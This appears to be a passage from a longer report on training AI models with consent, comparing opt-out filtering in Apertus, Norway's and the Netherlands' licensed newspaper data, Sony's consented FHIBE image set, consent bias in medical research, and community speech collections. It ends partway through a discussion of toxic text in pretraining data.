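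The Apertus team selected the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that supplied the most text to two large web corpora. It downloaded each site's robots.txt file in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. If a newspaper opted out in late 2024, for example, the filter also removed articles that Common Crawl had copied ten years earlier. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

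The team treated text as permitted unless it found an opt-out. It kept text from sites that had no robots.txt file or had gone offline. It did not check sites below the top million in each ranking, so a small blogger's refusal would probably have had no effect. If gardener58's forum had closed, the archived copy of his post would have counted as usable. Another filter replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders but, like the Common Pile's filter, left names and stories in place.

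Treating silence as permission also helps explain how Apertus could cover so many languages. Few sites in small languages have either refused AI training or chosen an open licence, so an open-licence rule would remove nearly all of the text that an opt-out rule keeps.

Apertus also guards against copying with a training method called Goldfish loss. Normally a model learns to predict every token in a passage. Goldfish loss skips a small fraction of them, about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion in this case, and skips the same ones whenever a passage recurs. Because the model is never trained to predict those tokens in that passage, its output tends to drift away from the original wording. To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some 128 times, and found that the method effectively prevented the models from reciting them. The method protects a rights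 holder's wording but does little for data subjects, who care about the facts.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus approaches the best fully open models on multilingual tests, and rivals or beats some open-weight models, whose developers release the weights but not the training data. But according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the team's own results showed the original 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

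Honouring opt-outs probably explains little of the gap. Two of Swissinfo's interviewees blame data restrictions for part of it, but the engineer also mentions training cycles, computing capacity and investment. Nobody has trained a second Apertus with the opted-out pages included, so it is impossible to separate the causes.

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the smaller model trained on a further 4 trillion tokens of text and other media, and the larger one on a further 2 trillion. Both can now process images and reason before they answer. Neither Public AI, which hosts the models, nor CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, said in its announcement whether the team had rechecked sites' opt-outs. Swissinfo reports that Apertus 2.0 should follow in 2027.

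### When silence means no

The small loss under an opt-out rule is almost no evidence of how large the loss would be under a consent-only rule. Suppose a share *n* of the web's text comes from sites that refuse, a share *y* from sites that agree, and the rest from sites that say nothing. An opt-out rule leaves 1 − *n* of the text, and an opt-in rule leaves only *y*. Fan and colleagues and the Apertus team measured *n*, which was about 8% for English, so *y* could be almost any value up to 92%.

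Only 79 of the 40,455 popular sites that Liu and colleagues followed, or 0.2%, explicitly allowed GPTBot. That share probably underestimates *y* under an opt-in rule, since sites have little reason to give permission while silence has the same effect. How often people change a setting at all is another rough hint about *y*. In Lawenda's data, at most 2.1% of a provider's customers had switched on an AI opt-out, while 17% of the artists on Squarespace had. Defaults stayed in place on 60–95% of a platform's sites.

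The table applies these rates to FineWeb's 18.5 trillion tokens and shows how many times a developer would have to repeat the remaining text to match the length of Apertus's training run. The calculation assumes that sites that agree supply an average amount of text.

| Rule | Assumption | Text left (trillion tokens) | Passes for 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 8% refuse | 17.0 | less than 1 |
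| Opt-in | 50% agree | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| Opt-in | 17% agree | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Opt-in | 2.1% agree | 0.39 | 39 |
| Opt-in | 0.2% agree | 0.04 | 415 |

Kandpal and colleagues expected diminishing returns at 16 passes over the same text. To make fewer passes than that, a developer would need consent to use about 5% of the text, or more if it also filtered for quality. For much of its web text, Apertus used only the highest-quality third. With the same filter, consent for 17% of the text would leave about 1 trillion tokens.

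Payment or platform defaults could raise these rates. If a law accepted a platform's default as consent, a company like Shoptet could opt in all its customers with one update, and most would probably leave the setting alone. Opt-in would then work much like opt-out, with the platform making the choice in both cases. A strict rule would not count defaults as consent, so it could leave less text than the table suggests.

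The sites that consent would also differ from the rest. Liu and colleagues found right-wing misinformation sites among the 79 that invited GPTBot, along with shops that may have hoped for more customers. Both benefit from appearing in a model's answers, whereas the owner of a hobby forum gains almost nothing from replying to a request for consent.

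## Removing and licensing books and newspapers: Norway and the Netherlands

In a small language, a few publishers own much of the well-edited text, so a developer can get permission for billions of words in one negotiation. Norway and the Netherlands have both licensed newspapers this way for their national language models. Norway first ran an experiment to measure how much the text improved model performance.

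### The Norwegian experiment

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rights holders asked the government for compensation if developers trained language models on their members' works. The government gave the question to the National Library, which worked with two universities on a project called Mímir. According to the library's *Mimirprosjektet teknisk rapport* (2024), the aim was to gather evidence for a possible compensation scheme. The rights holders agreed to the research. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers.

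*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two corpora. The base corpus has 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government documents, computer code, and public-domain books and newspapers. The extended corpus has 82 billion words, including an additional 18 billion words of books and 9 billion of newspapers that publishers still control. It also has about 15 billion more words of other material, mostly because the team kept the proportions of languages constant.

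About 70% of the base corpus came from two web collections, so it was far from consent-only. The experiment therefore measured what a model loses without publishers' works when it can still learn from everyone else's web pages.

The team trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each. It trained one model from scratch on each corpus. Two more started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Nine others each continued the base model's training on one kind of published material, such as newspapers or fiction. The last four were versions of the first four, fine-tuned on nearly 5,000 instructions.

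The team evaluated all the models on 28 tests, grouped into nine skills, including grammar, translation, summarising and world knowledge. The total score is the sum of the nine skill scores.

| Model, trained from scratch | Published text added (billion words) | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base corpus | 0 | 414.0 | |
| Extended corpus | 27.2 | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Base, then newspapers | 9.0 | 440.4 | +6.4% |
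| Base, then non-fiction books | 12.4 | 427.4 | +3.2% |
| Base, then non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Base, then all books and newspapers | 26.1 | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Base, then translated books | 4.7 | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Base, then fiction | 5.3 | 408.2 | −1.4% |

Newspapers alone gave almost all of the benefit. Their gain came from two skills, Norwegian language (38.3 to 58.2) and translation (41.6 to 52.9). The newspaper model did worse than the base model on truthfulness, reading comprehension, common sense and summarising.

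Some of these gains may reflect longer training. The models in the last six rows trained for about 16% longer than the base model, and the team did not train a control model on the base corpus for the same length of time.

### Why fiction lowered the score

The fiction model lost points mainly on truthfulness, reading comprehension, translation and summarising. Novels are unlikely to help with truthfulness, which is tested by checking whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Reading comprehension and summarising scores fell for all nine models that continued training on published material, so those losses are not specific to fiction.

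Training on fiction also raised four scores, and the model trained on it produced the most varied and readable text of all 17 models. Variety and readability made up one-ninth of the total score. If they had counted three times, the fiction model would have beaten the base model. No test covered storytelling, plot or descriptive writing, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new benchmarks for these skills. The result is therefore weak evidence that novels are worthless to developers and a poor reason to exclude novelists from a compensation scheme.

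### Starting from someone else's model

The benefit of publishers' text almost disappeared in the models that started from Mistral 7B. The one trained on the extended corpus scored 483.0 and the one trained on the base corpus 480.3, a gain of 0.6%. These models may already have learned from so much text that adding more made little difference. Another possible explanation is that Mistral's undisclosed training data included similar material, in which case the "base" version had learned from published works too.

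The team never released the models trained on publishers' works. It had planned to release the base models, but after seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering part of the base corpus. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text, then trained and released replacements that performed about as well.

### Norway's newspaper licence

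In December 2025 the National Library signed a licence with Kopinor, which negotiates copying rights for Norwegian authors and publishers. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the state pays 45 million kroner a year (about $4.5 million at ten kroner to the dollar), adjusted for inflation. The library may train on newspaper text once it is a year old, but not on photographs, magazines or the trade press.

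The licence is closer to a paid opt-out than to individual consent. Norwegian law lets a sufficiently representative organisation make agreements that also cover rights holders who never joined it. Once Kopinor has official approval to do this, a writer outside its member organisations is included unless she objects. Rights holders can withdraw works at any time, but only from future training. If so many withdraw that the remaining text is no longer representative, the library can renegotiate or leave the agreement.

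People who appear in the articles are not party to the agreement. Publishers can send the library a list of items to remove for reasons such as privacy or defamation, so a person named in an old court report would have to persuade the newspaper to list it.

Half the money goes to publishers and half to journalists who write text, as Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*. The journalists at each newspaper split its portion equally. Many will get 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, and some at small papers will get nearly 10,000. Nobody tried to pay people according to how much of their writing the model used, even though Norway has one journalists' union and one publishers' association. The union said that working out individual shares would have cost millions in administration.

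### The Borealis models

The National Library of Norway (2026) released its first Borealis models in May, in five sizes with up to 27 billion weights. Each size came in two versions, identical except that one was also trained on about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and introductions, based on the licensed newspapers. The versions trained on these exercises did slightly better on some measures. The library expected larger gains from pretraining on the newspapers, as it did for the models it launched on 10 August, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*.

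The listed pretraining text for NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, a preview model from later that month, contains 35.9 billion words. Licensed newspapers, which Norway paid for, supplied 3.5 billion of them, or 10%, and two web collections supplied 66%. The newspapers' share was largest in Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two written standards, where they provided 29% of the words, compared with 13% in Bokmål. Licensing newspapers adds little text in Northern Sámi, an Indigenous language that the government also wants its models to cover, because hardly any newspapers are published in it. They provided only about 24,000 of its 42 million words.

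Borealis is also built on Google's Gemma models, so it depends on whatever data Google used to train them. The Kopinor agreement explicitly excludes this earlier training. Nygård-Hansen's (2026) commentary, *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, praised the decision to pay for newspapers but argued that Norway was still far from real digital sovereignty.

Anyone, including companies, may build on the models, but the National Library of Norway does not call the models' licence open source. Users may not deliberately recreate the training data or offer a service that mainly replaces access to the licensed newspapers.

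Kopinor and the library have also negotiated an agreement on books, but the government's 2027 budget proposal contains no money for it. Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026) protested that books add long, connected arguments and more varied language. Mímir gives this claim only limited support, because adding all books to the newspapers lowered the total score, while adding only non-fiction raised it by 0.15 percentage points. The tests may not have measured the qualities Kopinor describes.

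### GPT-NL

The Dutch project GPT-NL tried to use only lawfully obtained data from the start. The research institute TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which provides computing for universities, started the project in late 2023. The government allocated €13.5 million to it, according to TNO.

The developers' main problem was a shortage of usable Dutch text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes 21 permissively licensed Dutch collections totalling 36 billion tokens. Even the shorter training run of Comma, the largest model trained on the Common Pile, used one trillion tokens, about 28 times as many.

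The project drew on several kinds of supply:

- It selected Dutch text from large existing collections, including Common Corpus and Common Crawl.
- Organisations contributed their own text. The KB, the Dutch national library, gave works that are out of copyright and has a seat on the project's content board.
- The team expanded some material with synthetic text, which the Common Pile team had left out because its licensing status is unsettled.
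- News publishers opened their archives.

The publishers' agreement dates from July 2025. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced that members of the publishers' association NDP Nieuwsmedia would provide articles from more than 30 national and regional titles, and that the news agency ANP would join. TNO expected this to double the amount of high-quality Dutch data. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* describes the agreements as paid and covering all major Dutch publishers. The publishers' articles are presumably not in the public corpus, which anyone may reuse.

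By February 2026 the model was ready for use, and the headline of CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026) called it the only language model that complies with the GDPR. Publishers' licences cannot establish compliance, because the GDPR protects the people mentioned in the articles. GPT-NL is meant for universities, researchers and public authorities rather than casual chat. Its developers have since concentrated on pilots, and IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* said a broader public release was still to come. In November, TNO reported that the publisher DPG Media was testing the model in its newsroom. The developers do not seem to have published a comparison with a similar model trained on the open web, so it is unknown how much their restrictions reduced GPT-NL's capability.

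### The price of paying every writer

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what developers would owe if they paid for all their text. They asked what it would cost to hire people to write an equally large dataset from scratch. They assumed that a worker types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost per word is then

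$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021,

or about $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

At this rate, the training text for most of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. For DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train, it would have cost about 6,000 times as much. Several recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion each. The cost would have exceeded 10% of annual revenue for eight of ten companies, and all of it for three. The largest developers earn far more now, so they could bear the cost more easily.

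The market price of a license should be far below the cost of producing the text, because the text already exists, readers and advertisers have paid for much of it, and a publisher can license the same archive to several developers. The few known prices only partly support this.

| Text | Words | Cost at $3.85 an hour | Real figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel | 70,000 | $150 | About $3,000 per book in Anthropic's settlement with authors, for past copying |
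| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 40 million | $85,560 | $32 million to produce the 15th edition |
| Licensed newspapers in the Borealis preview | 3.5 billion | $7.6 million | About $4.5 million a year for the licence |

Producing the *Britannica* cost about 80 cents a word. Norway pays about 0.13 cents a word each year for its newspapers, roughly 600 times less. But Kandpal and Raffel assumed such a low wage that Norway's payments will exceed their estimate after two years. Norway's total bill is small because the library licensed only a few billion words. At the same rate, ten trillion words would cost nearly $13 billion a year, though few developers would pay newspaper prices for ordinary web pages.

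### Who could afford to ask

Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge the objection that compulsory payment could strengthen the richest companies, because start-ups and research groups could not pay. They suggest royalties, much like the levy in India's stalled proposal. But writers would earn little in royalties from a public model like Borealis, which the library gives away.

Norway's approach helps smaller companies because the state pays for the text once and lets them build on the resulting models. However, the library may not pass the newspapers on, so a company that wants to train its own model has to negotiate with the publishers itself. The cost is significant even for governments. Two years of Norway's licence cost around €8 million, more than half of GPT-NL's budget.

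A strict consent-only rule would also prevent Norway from building Borealis on Gemma unless Google had obtained consent for Gemma's training data. Starting from Gemma is what makes Borealis affordable. In the Mímir tests, the model that started from Mistral 7B and trained without publishers' works scored 480, while the one trained from scratch with all of them scored 442. By that measure, a small country would lose more from losing access to foreign models than from losing access to its own books and newspapers.

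## Collecting data by consent: the FHIBE image set and who takes part

In November 2025 Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), the best-documented attempt so far to get full consent for an AI dataset. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults, taken in 81 countries and territories. Developers can use it to test whether computer vision systems, which analyse images, work equally well for different people. Sony paid everyone in the pictures and asked for their consent, which open licences and opt-outs do not require.

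### How Sony asked

Sony hired data vendors, companies that pay large numbers of people for small online tasks, to collect the FHIBE images. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, report that the vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the time the work was estimated to take. The median person pictured received 12 times that minimum. Vendors could not reward participants for recruiting friends or help people sign up, because Sony did not want anyone to feel pressured or rushed.

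The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists what vendors had to tell people beforehand, including the pay range, the public release of the photographs, and the risk that someone might use them for deepfakes or to invent a false identity. Any second person who posed in a photograph also had to sign a consent form. In about 10% of the images, Sony painted over bystanders and details such as number plates using a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on images scraped from the web. Under a strict consent-only rule, Sony would have needed another way to protect the bystanders.

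Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony promises to handle requests within 30 days, replace the photograph with a similar one where it can, and email everyone who has downloaded the set to tell them to delete the old version. Withdrawal does not affect software or publications that others have already derived from the data. Like any dataset published for download, FHIBE would probably still not meet the US Senate bill's conditions for consent.

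The rules also excluded some people. The materials were all in English, so participants had to pass a short English test. Sony excluded mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, probably because those four states have their own biometric or consumer privacy laws. If so, laws meant to protect people's face data have kept those people out of a dataset used to check whether face recognition works for them.

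### Paperwork, fraud and cost

The vendors delivered 28,703 photographs, and Sony published just over a third of them. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for not meeting its specifications. It rejected another 5,855, about one in five of those delivered, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms, although it was paying for properly documented consent.

Sony then removed 3,848 more because it suspected that people had submitted pictures of someone else. Some photographs turned up in online searches, and others showed landmarks that did not match the stated location. The vendors paid more for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, and the rejected pictures were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the higher pay encouraged fraud. They checked 400 of the remaining people more closely and found 14 (3.5%) whose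 pictures were online.

The photographs cost about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to roughly $74 per published image. This total excludes the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked at least part-time on the project over two to three years.

LAION-5B, a public list of scraped images that developers have used to train image generators, has about 5.85 billion entries, more than half a million times as many as FHIBE. At $10.75 each, that many consented photographs would cost about $63 billion before any checking. Pictures without people are cheaper, but even at the $1.08 per image spent on GeoDE, a collection of 61,940 photographs of objects, matching LAION-5B's size would cost $6.3 billion.

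### A small set is enough for testing

A test set can be much smaller than a training set because it only has to show where a model makes mistakes, but it needs accurate labels. FHIBE's participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, details that researchers using scraped photographs usually have to guess. Annotators also marked up to 33 points on each body and outlined features such as arms, hair and jewellery.

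The table compares FHIBE with four other image sets that researchers use to test for bias. A higher diversity score means the images in a set differ more from one another.

| Set | Consent of people pictured | Images or videos | From Africa | Visual diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | Yes | 10,318 | 44.7% | 69.6 |
| Casual Conversations v1 | Yes | 45,186 | 0% | 28.7 |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Yes | 26,467 | 0% | 41.9 |
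| FACET | No | 31,702 | 2.8% | 93.5 |
| MIAP | No | 13,762 | 1.7% | 151.2 |

Paying people and setting targets for each group brought in many Africans, who are largely missing from the other sets. But FHIBE's photographs are less varied than those in FACET and MIAP, and people tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. This is probably why models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets for many tasks. A model could score well on FHIBE and still perform poorly on photographs of crowded streets.

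Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and outlining bodies. The pattern varied between models, but they tended to do best on people under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry.

The detailed labels helped explain some of the differences. One face detector did worse on men partly because it had trouble with bald heads. Models that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more. A developer could make these models less sensitive to hairstyles without collecting more women's faces.

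Tests with FHIBE also found stereotypes in general-purpose models. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, sometimes answered a neutral question about a person's job with "drug dealer" or "thief". When the researchers asked it what crime someone had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

FHIBE's licence forbids training, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. The set would be too small for pretraining anyway, and even some tests have few images to draw on. The researchers grouped people by the combination of pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone, which produced 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each.

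### Who says yes

Sony could keep recruiting until it had enough people from a group, but a consent-only rule for the web would limit developers to data from whoever agreed. The best evidence on who agrees comes from medicine, where researchers have long asked patients for permission to use their records.

Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, reviewed 17 such studies. Of 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% agreed, with rates from 36.6% to 92.9% across studies. Those who agreed often differed from the rest, but in no consistent direction. Women were less likely than men to consent in four studies and more likely in two, while six found no difference. In the six studies that examined health, those who agreed were sicker than the other patients in some and healthier in others. Researchers therefore cannot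 apply one standard correction for this bias.

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies, including a randomised trial that compared the two procedures directly. Researchers in South Australia wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records, and wrote to 1,129 mothers. Only 21% of those who had to opt in did so, while 95.6% of those who had to opt out stayed in. Since just 4.4% objected when silence meant yes, most of the mothers who were missing under opt-in had probably not meant to refuse. The experiments on web opt-outs had no opt-in group to compare.

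The mothers who opted in were older and better off. Those with a university education were more than three times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16. Under opt-out, education and income made no significant difference.

The average consent rate across the opt-in studies was 84%, but this is too high an estimate for strangers on the web. Nearly half of the people counted came from one American telephone survey, which asked parents for permission at the end of an interview they had already agreed to. For requests by post, the average consent rate was 56.5%.

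Geneva's university hospitals got a much lower consent rate by post. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, studied 44,819 patients whom the hospitals had asked for permission to use their data in research. Only 23% signed, 6% refused, and most of the rest never replied. Those who signed were older than those who did not respond, with a median age of 54 against 44. They were also more likely to be Swiss, to speak French and to have cancer, but less likely to have dementia or a drug problem.

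People may be less willing to help an AI company than a hospital. The campaign group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Almost 75% had heard of Meta's plans to train AI on personal data, and only 7% wanted theirs used, according to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). noyb opposes the training, and people who don't actively want it might still tap "agree" in an app. Even so, the result suggests consent rates for social media posts would be well below most of the medical figures.

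### How a corpus shifts

Suppose a corpus contains a million posts, 700,000 by graduates and 300,000 by people who left school at 16. If 30% of the graduates consent but only 10% of the early leavers do, which is close to the ratio in the Australian trial, the developer keeps 210,000 posts by graduates and 30,000 by early leavers. The early leavers' share of the corpus falls from 30% to 12.5%.

In general, if a group wrote a share *p* of the corpus and consents at rate *b*, while everyone else consents at rate *a*, its new share is

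*pb* ÷ (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

| Consent rates (graduates, early leavers) | Graduates' posts | Early leavers' posts | Early leavers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent needed | 700,000 | 300,000 | 30% |
| 30%, 10% | 210,000 | 30,000 | 12.5% |
| 90%, 70% | 630,000 | 210,000 | 25% |
| 20%, 20% | 140,000 | 60,000 | 30% |

The gap between the groups is 20 percentage points in both the second and third rows, but the makeup of the corpus shifts much more in the second. The shift depends on the ratio of the groups' consent rates, which can be much larger when few people agree. If both groups agree at the same low rate, the corpus shrinks but keeps its proportions.

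The Geneva letters had this effect. People without Swiss nationality were 47% of the patients in the analysis but only about 36% of those who signed.

### What reweighting can repair

Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by reweighting, that is, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. In the example, each early leaver's post would get a weight of 30 ÷ 12.5 = 2.4 and each graduate's post a weight of 70 ÷ 87.5 = 0.8. A developer could likewise restore the original proportions by showing the model each early leaver's post three times as often as each graduate's.

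The correction makes the data less informative. For estimating an average, the usual measure of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

240,000² ÷ (210,000 × 0.8² + 30,000 × 2.4²) = 187,500.

The 240,000 weighted posts therefore carry about as much information as 187,500 unweighted ones. Repeating posts also gives a language model no new text, so it would still train on only a tenth of what the early leavers wrote.

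Reweighting works only for traits that researchers have recorded. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, studied 2,202 men due for a first prostate biopsy at a veterans' hospital in North Carolina. The hospital had asked them to join a study that took blood samples, and 56% had given written consent. The biopsies found cancer in 58% of those who consented and 69% of the others. The consenters were slightly younger and had lower scores on a blood test for cancer, but adjusting for such differences widened the gap. Their odds of having cancer were 0.61 times those of the other men before the adjustment and 0.41 times afterwards. Weighting by age, race and test results would not have made this sample representative. The blood sample may have put off some of the men, so the gap could be smaller when researchers ask only for records.

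Reweighting a sample cannot restore a group that is missing entirely. In *The impact of consent on observational research*, Macleod and Watt (2008) re-examined a study of breast cancer care for affluent and deprived women that had used medical records without asking for consent. The researchers had later asked for consent to a questionnaire, which made it possible to check what the study would have found with only the women who agreed. None of those women had locally advanced or metastatic cancer when first diagnosed.

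Researchers also need to know something about the people who did not agree. Kho and colleagues recommend recording a few basic facts about every eligible patient, which means using some data without consent. An AI developer using web data rarely knows an author's age or schooling, and finding out would mean collecting more personal data. EU law has a narrow exception for bias testing.

*Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* reports Rothstein and Shoben's claim, which others dispute, that people overestimate consent bias and that statistical techniques can correct it. The veterans' study is evidence against relying on such corrections.

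Making consent requests easier to answer may do more good. In *Comparison of the Response to an Electronic Versus a Traditional Informed Consent*, patients gave full consent more often through an electronic form than at a face-to-face appointment. With the electronic form, there were also smaller differences between patients who agreed and those who did not, possibly because people too ill to attend an appointment could still fill it in.

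### When asking adds people

In all these examples, consent requirements removed people from existing data. For many languages, little data exists, and asking people to contribute is the main way to get more.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, runs Common Voice, a collection of speech for training speech recognition systems. Volunteers read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings. Mozilla's *Release live* (2025) reports that the December 2025 version had 38,932 hours of recordings in 289 languages, of which volunteers had checked 25,886 hours.

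Common Voice's mix of languages is very different from the web's. Pashto, which has more than 60 million speakers, grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours in the December 2025 version, according to *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026). Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) reports that the March 2026 version had 3,891 hours of Catalan from 36,911 people and 3,766 hours of English from 99,724 people. Catalan has far fewer speakers than English, but its volunteers each recorded nearly three times as much on average.

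Common Voice therefore has a selection bias too, towards languages whose speakers organise. It also has some of the rules of a data commons. Mozilla released version 18 under a CC0 dedication, which waives copyright, but under the March 2026 datasheets users may not identify speakers or share copies of the data.

Te Hiku Media, a radio station that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, keeps tighter control of its data. It first asked elders to read phrases aloud at the station, then opened the project to everyone. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech. The station's licence allows it to use the recordings only for the benefit of the Māori people, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Mahelona and Jones (2020),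 in *Indigenous ASR*, say that the recordings enabled Te Hiku to build the first speech recogniser for Māori.

The station later expanded its training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) fell from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku also switched to a newer type of model, so the extra data does not explain all of the improvement. Scoop (2024), a New Zealand news site, put the accuracy of Te Hiku's tools at 92% and called them the best in the world.

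Much of this material was probably used with the community's permission, not each speaker's. The ten-day campaign supplied only a small part of the 5,000 hours, and Te Hiku has archived its own broadcasts since 1990. For another set of broadcast recordings, New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), published conditions that ruled out financial gain and any reuse the parties had not agreed to. People who spoke on the radio decades ago could hardly have agreed to AI training, so a strict consent-only rule might block some of this work.

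Community control also affected which model Te Hiku released. Many people in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", and earlier models had still spelled their words correctly. A new version had a lower error rate overall but wrote "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which is nonsense, so Te Hiku's language specialists would not approve it. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English speech had caused the problem. They fixed it by adding about 90 hours of recordings from people across New Zealand and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages.

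## Harmful text in pretraining data

A corpus built by consent would contain little abuse, extremist writing or leaked private information, because the people who wrote such text and the people it targets would seldom agree to its use. Developers already try to remove some of this material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and scrubbing personal details before pretraining a language model. But several experiments suggest that a model trained on almost no abusive text can be harder to make safe.

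### Prejudice in old books

A corpus can satisfy a strict permission rule and still contain a lot of prejudiced text. Much of Common Corpus, for example, consists of 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers, whose authors and subjects are long dead.

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, built a filter for this material because existing filters, trained on modern web pages, worked badly on it. The existing filter they tested gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of banned words are no better, and in one newspaper collection a word from a widely used list always referred to female dogs or other animals.

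The team scored each passage from 0 to 3 in five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A passage that mentions a stereotype neutrally scores 0, one that implies a prejudice scores 1, one that states it clearly scores 2, and one that promotes hatred or calls for violence scores 3. They scored a few passages by hand, then chose Llama 3.1, the language model whose scores agreed best with theirs, and used it to score two million passages in nine languages.

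Most passages scored 0. Violence was the most common problem, partly because the model flagged almost any description of a violent event. In each of the other categories, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. The team used about 640,000 of the scored passages to train Celadon, a small classifier that scores 100,000 passages in five minutes, compared with almost three and a half hours for Llama. Celadon's accuracy was only 70–75% on a measure the team chose because toxic passages are so rare.

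The treatment depends on a passage's total score out of 15. Llama rewrites passages that total 7 or more and writes a content warning for those that total 4 to 6 or score 3 in a single category. The rest stay as they are. The pipeline drops nothing, because open text is scarce, and Arnett and colleagues expect it to preserve the vast majority of the data. Their scores support this, because a total of 7 requires points in at least three categories, and so in at least two besides violence. If fewer than 5% of passages score in each of the four categories other than violence, fewer than 10% can score in two or more of them, and the real share is probably much lower.

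When a passage contains only hatred, Llama rewrites it as an argument against hatred, which adds opinions to the corpus that the passage's author never held. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which tested a different rewriting method, reports much less toxic models and slightly worse writing. Stronger rewriting sometimes removed sarcasm, emotion and the original tone.

Carefully chosen modern text also contains harmful material. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran a classifier on a 100-million-word corpus that includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. It labelled 3.12% of the sentences as toxic, compared with 0.95% in a much larger mixture of Wikipedia and other books.

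Private details are also hard to remove. Langlais and colleagues replaced phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in Common Corpus with invented ones. With its standard settings, their software found only 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers. Adding search patterns raised this to 85%.

### A dose of forum text

Developers usually filter out toxic text because models tend to imitate their training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether some toxic text might help if the model is later fine-tuned. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning suppresses toxic behaviour without erasing the mechanism behind it. A model with a clearer concept of toxicity might therefore be easier to steer away from it.

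The researchers trained models with about a billion weights on C4, a filtered web corpus, and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often hateful discussions. They raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points while keeping the amount of C4 text constant. A consent-only developer could not repeat this experiment, because it could not ask the anonymous posters for permission.

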